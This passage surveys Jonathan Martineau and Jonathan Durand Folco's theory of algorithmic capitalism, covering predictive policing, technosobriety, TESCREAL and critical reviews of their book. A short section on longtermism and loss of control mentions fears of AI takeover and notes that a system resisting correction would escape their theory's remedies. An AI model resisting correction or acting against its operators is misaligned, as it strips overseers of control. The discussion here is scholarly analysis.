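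Martineau summarised the evidence in an interview with Aurélien Berthier, the editor of a Belgian magazine (Berthier 2024, *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*). He says that Google pioneered a business model that then spread to farming, finance, manufacturing and retail. After the crisis, the largest technology companies also overtook banks and oil companies in profitability and market value. In the same interview, Durand Folco says that they prefer "algorithmic" to "data" or "platform" capitalism because companies use the data both to earn money and to train AI.

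The rise of these companies does not prove that data extraction was responsible for it. Apple earns most of its money from devices, Microsoft sells software and computing, and Amazon runs shops and warehouses. They all use data, but so do banks and supermarkets. To show that a new way of making profit has become dominant, Martineau and Durand Folco would need to distinguish profit that depends on extracting data from profit made by selling ordinary goods and services. The spread of the model to other industries is better evidence, because it concerns how companies operate, not just how investors value them.

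Rival theories give the same period other names. Supporters of *technofeudalism*, such as the economists Cédric Durand and Yanis Varoufakis, compare platform owners to feudal lords who live on rent. Uber, for instance, takes a share of each fare without owning the car. Martineau and Durand Folco agree that rent matters, but think this approach plays down production and the exploitation of workers. Supporters of *cognitive capitalism* think knowledge has become the main source of wealth, a description that fits software engineers better than coltan miners. Martineau and Durand Folco conclude that both ideas capture part of the present and work best as metaphors.

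Brenner's history suggests a further argument against the feudal comparison. Feudal lords lived on what they took from peasants by legal and military power, not on sales in a competitive market, whereas technology companies compete with each other and spend heavily on algorithms for that reason. The exploitation of workers is not enough to refute technofeudalism, since feudal lords also depended on other people's labour. The disagreement is about how platform owners get their income. If Amazon profits mainly by producing and delivering things more cheaply than its rivals, it is behaving like a capitalist firm, but the feudal comparison is stronger if it profits mainly by charging sellers who have nowhere else to go.

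## Public views on AI and the criticism they met, 2023–2026

In 2023 Martineau and Durand Folco co-wrote two articles for the Montreal newspaper *Le Devoir*, one on regulating AI and the other on Montreal's claim to lead in responsible AI. People who make that claim often cite the Montreal Declaration, a list of ethical principles for AI that the Université de Montréal launched in 2018.

In *Le capital algorithmique*, Martineau and Durand Folco reject what they call the "ethical mirage", as Ouellet (2024) reports in *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, a long review of the book. They distinguish an ethics of AI, which sets standards for designing and using a system, from a critical theory of AI, which also aims to uncover the power relations around the system and explain the economy that produced it. If a police force buys software to predict crime, an ethicist might check the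 data for bias. A critical theorist would also ask why the force wanted predictions. Martineau answers that police use them to stretch budgets cut by austerity.

The distinction matters because a company can adopt a list of principles without changing who owns it or how it makes money. But it is less sharp than it seems, since an ethicist can also ask about ownership. Martineau and Durand Folco also have their own ethics, a form of virtue ethics meant to encourage collective resistance.

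In the 2024 interview with Berthier, Durand Folco recalls that Canada passed a law to make digital platforms share revenue with news media, and that Meta responded by blocking news on its networks. He concludes that large companies have too much influence over governments that try to regulate them. But the law partly succeeded, because Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations 100 million dollars a year.

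### Steering without force

In the same interview, Martineau explains *algorithmic governmentality*, the steering of behaviour through data, incentives and control of what people see, without direct force. He credits Shoshana Zuboff with showing how it works. In his account, those who use this power care more about what people do than what they think.

Political microtargeting is one of Martineau's examples. A campaign can use psychological profiles and reactions to political posts to target voters, much as a shop can infer from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant and send her advertisements for baby products. Martineau says that messages attacking Hillary Clinton in 2016 were meant less to change minds than to bring out people who might otherwise have stayed at home. Many small interventions could together change the result of a close vote, and he thinks the Brexit referendum showed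 this too.

This is more plausible than the idea that advertisers can reprogramme voters. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so a small effect on turnout could have been enough to change the result. But so could many other things, and Martineau does not estimate how many people the messages brought to the polls.

Martineau also discusses insurers testing sensors in cars. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and brakes at stop signs gets a good score and a cheaper policy. The insurer could also raise the premium as soon as the driver runs a red light, or stop the car from starting if the driver hasn't paid the premium. Martineau says that companies present such systems as good for customers but use them mainly to increase profit. Both can be true, since careful drivers save money and other road users may be safer. Disabling a car doesn't fit his own definition,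 because it is direct force rather than an incentive like a discount.

Martineau wants people to ask who decides which behaviour is desirable and whether that decision is democratically controlled. As an example, he says that committees of experts, not elected representatives, chose the Covid precautions. The example is weak, at least for Quebec, where ministers took expert advice but issued the orders themselves, and police enforced a curfew with fines.

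On 15 February 2024, Martineau gave a webinar on algorithms to people who work with young people, for a Quebec round table on digital literacy. Printemps numérique's *Understanding Algorithms Clearly with Jonathan Martineau* describes how he explained the influence of algorithms on information, attention and behaviour online, and suggested ways for teachers and families to help young people become more critical users.

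### Predictive policing

Martineau calls predictive policing a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is the easiest of his public claims to test. Police forces in the United States, Canada and several European countries use software to predict where crime will happen and who is likely to commit it. The software learns from past arrests, which over-represent African Americans in the United States and Indigenous people in Canada. Police then watch these groups and their neighbourhoods more closely, make more arrests there and add the new arrests to the data.

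He gives no figures, but a simple example shows when he is right. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second. Each year they send out 100 patrols, divided in proportion to past arrests, and each patrol makes one arrest wherever it goes. After a year, the totals are 120 and 80. The first district's share stays at 60 per cent every year, so the old bias persists without growing.

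If the police now send every patrol to the district with more arrests, the totals after a year are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen to 80 per cent. After two years they are 260 and 40, and its share is almost 87 per cent. Nobody is looking for crime in the second district, so nothing in the data can correct the mistake.

Whether the bias grows therefore depends on how the police use the prediction. But in both cases the arrest records hide that crime is equal, which is enough to refute the claim that the software is neutral. Reports from victims would help because they don't depend on where patrols go, although people who distrust the police may not call them. The example also assumes equal crime from the start. If the first district had more crime, its residents might want the extra patrols, and the police could not tell from arrest records alone which situation they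 were in.

### Red lines and technosobriety

Some American authorities have tested software that uses prisoners' past behaviour and social background to estimate whether they are safe to release. Durand Folco says it gave Black prisoners less access to parole because it had learned from earlier injustice. The people affected may also be unable to find out how such software reached its conclusion.

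Martineau would allow automation where a decision has little effect on anyone's life, or where officials can easily explain the criteria. He wants firm limits so that people continue to make decisions that are opaque or have serious consequences, such as those on loans, benefits and visas. Applicants would then have someone to hold responsible, but the prejudice would remain, since human decisions produced the biased data.

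Durand Folco also calls for *technosobriety*, a collective, democratically chosen limit on digital technology and its uses. This would mean a smaller technical infrastructure, fewer device and software upgrades, and less digital technology where it is not essential. Martineau shares the aim, as their joint book ends with a case for technosober planning. Neither wants to abolish computing, and Durand Folco expects even a post-capitalist society to need AI for some purposes. Deciding which purposes are essential is difficult. A hospital's scanning software is an easy case, but a translation tool may be a convenience for one person and the only way to deal with a government office for another.

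Éric Martin and Sébastien Mussi, who teach philosophy in Quebec colleges, would go further. The magazine *Relations* asked whether people were objecting to ChatGPT for the right reasons, and published their answer beside one by Durand Folco and Martineau in *ChatGPT* (Martin, Mussi and colleagues, 2024). Martin and Mussi accept that plagiarism and biased software are real problems, but think something worse is happening. They argue that people become human by learning a language and entering a culture, which schools exist to help them do, and that if machines take over that role, children lose their connection to other people and to a shared world. They want schools to stop introducing digital technology until someone proves beyond doubt that it brings major educational benefits, and society to "unplug" capitalist machines.

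Durand Folco and Martineau start with work, arguing that employers can use ChatGPT to demand more from each person and that workers who can pay for the best versions gain an advantage over those who can't. Image generators learn from artists' pictures and then compete with the artists. OpenAI's contractor Sama paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label violent text, and several of them developed post-traumatic stress. Durand Folco and Martineau also cite a February 2023 estimate that adding ChatGPT to search engines would multiply the carbon emissions of each search by five, though that estimate is of little use for judging today's systems.

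Neither pair replies to the other. Both blame capitalism, but they would judge a well-run AI tutor differently. Durand Folco and Martineau would have fewer objections if a public body owned it, paid its data workers properly and ran it on little energy. Martin and Mussi would still worry, because the child would be learning from a machine.

### Longtermism and loss of control

Martin and Mussi end with the English words "shut it all down", a phrase from a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Martin and Mussi use it instead to defend education and culture.

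Martineau and Durand Folco criticise the milieu Yudkowsky belongs to, which they call *TESCREAL*. The term is Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's critical label for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermists think improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, because far more people may live then than now.

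The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, put numbers to the longtermist argument. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average (10^16 × 10^-8). On this reasoning, a tiny reduction in the risk from AI could matter more than ending a present injustice. Critics can object that nobody can measure such small changes in risk, or that possible people don't count as much as living ones.

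In the English summary of their book, Durand Folco and Martineau object to these ideas on political grounds, calling them pro-technology and pro-capital and tracing them to an odd partnership between Oxford philosophers and technology billionaires. They treat TESCREAL as the inner core of a wider Silicon Valley ideology, according to which connectivity, technical solutions and free markets will solve social problems. Their account may explain why the ideas attract money, but it does not show that Bostrom's argument is wrong.

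Martineau returned to the subject in a chapter with Durand Folco and Myriam Lavoie-Moore, who has also written about AI from a Marxist feminist position. The chapter's title refers to a tension between techno-utopia and catastrophism in longtermist, eugenicist and escapist visions of the future. Yudkowsky is a good example, as he has hoped for great things from AI and also wants governments to stop its development. Durand Folco's CV of June 2025 lists the chapter as forthcoming that year in a French collection on how people imagine technological development.

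He also doesn't fit the description of the whole group as pro-technology. People whom critics call TESCREAL often reply that the label groups together movements that disagree with each other. Many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention for people alive today, and many longtermists want to slow AI down. The transhumanist James Hughes, writing with Eli Sennesh in 2023, compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing tradition of thinking about the future. Gebru and Torres's supporters can answer that groups may share funders, members and assumptions without agreeing on everything. That reply supports the label as a description of the groups' history, but critics still have to answer each argument separately.

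In these public statements, Martineau does not discuss loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The introduction to *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an issue of Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme to which he contributed, dismisses fears of a computer taking over society as currently unfounded. Four editors wrote that introduction, so it does not necessarily reflect his own view, and they were judging systems far less capable of acting alone than today's.

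The Berthier interview comes closest to the subject when Durand Folco warns that officials may rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. In that case people give up control, and they could take it back by changing the rules. A system that resisted correction would be harder to address with Martineau's theory. Public ownership would change who gives the system instructions but wouldn't ensure that it followed them.

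### Ouellet's case against the book

Maxime Ouellet, who teaches at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal, is himself critical of digital capitalism. He praises the book's survey of the literature, which has about 870 notes, but thinks Martineau and Durand Folco fall far short of their ambition to produce a new "grand theory". His title recalls *Misère de la philosophie*, Marx's attack on the socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

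Ouellet mainly criticises their view of technology for lacking a critical theory. They write that the problem is not AI in itself but the capitalist social relation that surrounds it and determines much of its development. Ouellet takes them to mean that technology is neutral and could serve good ends under other owners. In his view, capitalist and military aims shaped AI itself. It grew out of cybernetics, the post-war science of communication and control, whose founders treated both people and machines as processors of information. Today's systems look for correlations that let their owners influence behaviour without needing to understand its causes.

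The charge that Martineau and Durand Folco treat technology as neutral goes too far. If capitalism determines much of AI's path, it also affects what engineers build, and Durand Folco tells Berthier that society should reclaim digital technology and shrink it. But they don't explain which features of AI come from capitalism and which would remain useful without it. A publicly owned Alexa, for example, might stop selling products but would still have to record what people say at home. Ouellet's objection about correlation also remains unanswered.

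Ouellet accuses them of dismissing earlier philosophers of technology too quickly, especially Lewis Mumford, whom they call a determinist. Mumford thought the first great machine was a form of social organisation, the hierarchy that built the Egyptian pyramids with simple tools. This view is hard to reconcile with determinism, even though he also gave the clock a leading part in industrial history. They say they reject such sweeping theories because these hide conflict and the chances of emancipation. That explains why they wanted another approach, but it does not justify calling Mumford a determinist.

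Ouellet's second objection is that they exaggerate how new algorithmic capital is. Marketing departments were profiling consumers soon after the Second World War, and large corporations have long profited from patents, brands and other intangible assets. He reports that such assets make up 95 per cent of the value of the five largest listed companies. He sees data as another intangible asset, and cites regulation theorists who regard platforms as a continuation of finance-led capitalism.

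Ouellet also denies that users who post on Facebook produce value in Marx's sense. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours to compile a database, but anyone with access can copy it in a second. By Marx's measure, the database's value depends on the time a new copy takes, so it is worth almost nothing. The company can charge for it only by keeping others out. Ouellet concludes that technology giants mostly capture value that workers produce elsewhere.

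Martineau and Durand Folco partly answer the criticism about novelty by describing the move from neoliberalism to algorithmic capitalism as a mixture of "ruptures and continuities", which allows for the continuity Ouellet describes. They still need a test that distinguishes a new stage from a new phase of the old one, especially as the regulation theorists Ouellet cites use the same school of economics and reach the opposite conclusion. They have not answered the argument about copying. *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme* printed articles by both sides in the same issue, and its editors present novelty as the point that divides them, but neither article settles the question.

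Ouellet's third objection is that Martineau and Durand Folco mistake neoliberalism for a list of economic policies, such as privatisation and free trade. He considers it above all a social philosophy, which he traces to Friedrich Hayek. Hayek described the market as a mechanism that transmits information among individuals, none of whom could know enough to plan an economy. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network in the 1950s, drew on Hayek's ideas. Ouellet therefore sees algorithmic governmentality as the fulfilment of neoliberalism, while Martineau and Durand Folco think it replaces neoliberalism.

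Martineau's insurance example suggests a reply that he doesn't make. Hayek valued markets because they coordinate knowledge that no central body possesses. An insurer with a sensor in every car gathers that knowledge in one place and adjusts each driver's premium itself. This resembles planning by a private company more than Hayek's market. Ouellet could answer that Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, had already adapted these ideas to planning inside large corporations.

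Ouellet makes the same objection about language and ethics. He says the book neglects language, through which a society expresses its norms and debates its aims, and he draws on the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag, as Martin and Mussi do in *Relations*. He also finds the virtue ethics abstract and too ready to credit activists with virtue. He would rather start from the norms each society already has and build institutions to protect them. Durand Folco proposes such institutions in his red lines and public debates, and Martineau's questions about who defines good behaviour concern collective self-government. Neither offers a comparable answer on language, which is a serious gap in a theory of AI now that people talk to chatbots every day. Neither appears to have published a direct reply to Ouellet.

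### A liberal objection

In *Jonathan Durand Folco et Jonathan Martineau, Le capital algorithmique*, Mircea Vultur (2023), a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, finds the book clear, instructive and well documented, and says it avoids alarmism. But he considers some of its claims speculative, including the idea that algorithmic capital serves American imperialism, and complains of strong anti-Americanism. The references to Trotsky and Lenin also irritate him.

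Vultur's complaint about anti-Americanism is only partly fair. In their English summary, Durand Folco and Martineau name both the United States and China as powers that exploit poorer countries. Vultur may still be right about the book's tone. A claim about imperialism also needs evidence that the American government and Silicon Valley act together, not just that both benefit.

Vultur's deeper disagreement with Martineau and Durand Folco is about planning. They propose nationalising the telecommunications companies Bell and Vidéotron and using AI to help plan the economy. Vultur prefers to trust the small, spontaneous adjustments of a market, a position close to Hayek's. Martineau and Durand Folco reply in general terms that planning should be democratic and that algorithms have limits as well as uses. Durand Folco has since co-written an article on how citizens might define needs democratically.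 Neither the reply nor the article fully addresses Hayek's point that people often can't state what they know or want until they have to choose.

### *Algorithmic Capital* in English

The English edition of Martineau and Durand Folco's book, *Algorithmic Capital* (Verso Books), made these arguments available to a wider audience in autumn 2026. One bookseller listed publication for 22 September, while a German shop lists it for 13 October and names David Broder as the translator. Saint Paul University had given Durand Folco 2,000 dollars towards the translation in 2023.

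Martineau's name now comes first. The subtitle no longer includes "accumulation" and "power" and is now *Resistance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and Verso's description mentions generative AI. The book still has twenty theses, and the theses on critical theory, governmentality and virtue that Ouellet discusses keep their old numbers. This suggests an updated translation more than a new book, so Ouellet's objections probably still apply.

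No reviews or interviews about the English edition seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The praise that Verso Books prints includes a sentence from Vultur on the book's ambition and wealth of information but omits his reservations. Beverley Best, who has written on Marx's theory of fetishism, welcomes the distinction between an ethics and a critical theory of AI.

Around the start of December, Verso published on its website the first part of *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism*, an essay on American and Chinese AI. The essay is probably Martineau's, since the file name of its cover image is a misspelling of his surname. It also returns to a subject he and Giuliana Facciolli had written about in *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, where they argued that AI was reshaping relations between capitalist states. *The Varieties of Algorithmic Capitalism* begins with how American companies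 dominated large language models after ChatGPT, then turns to the arrival of Chinese models that anyone can download.
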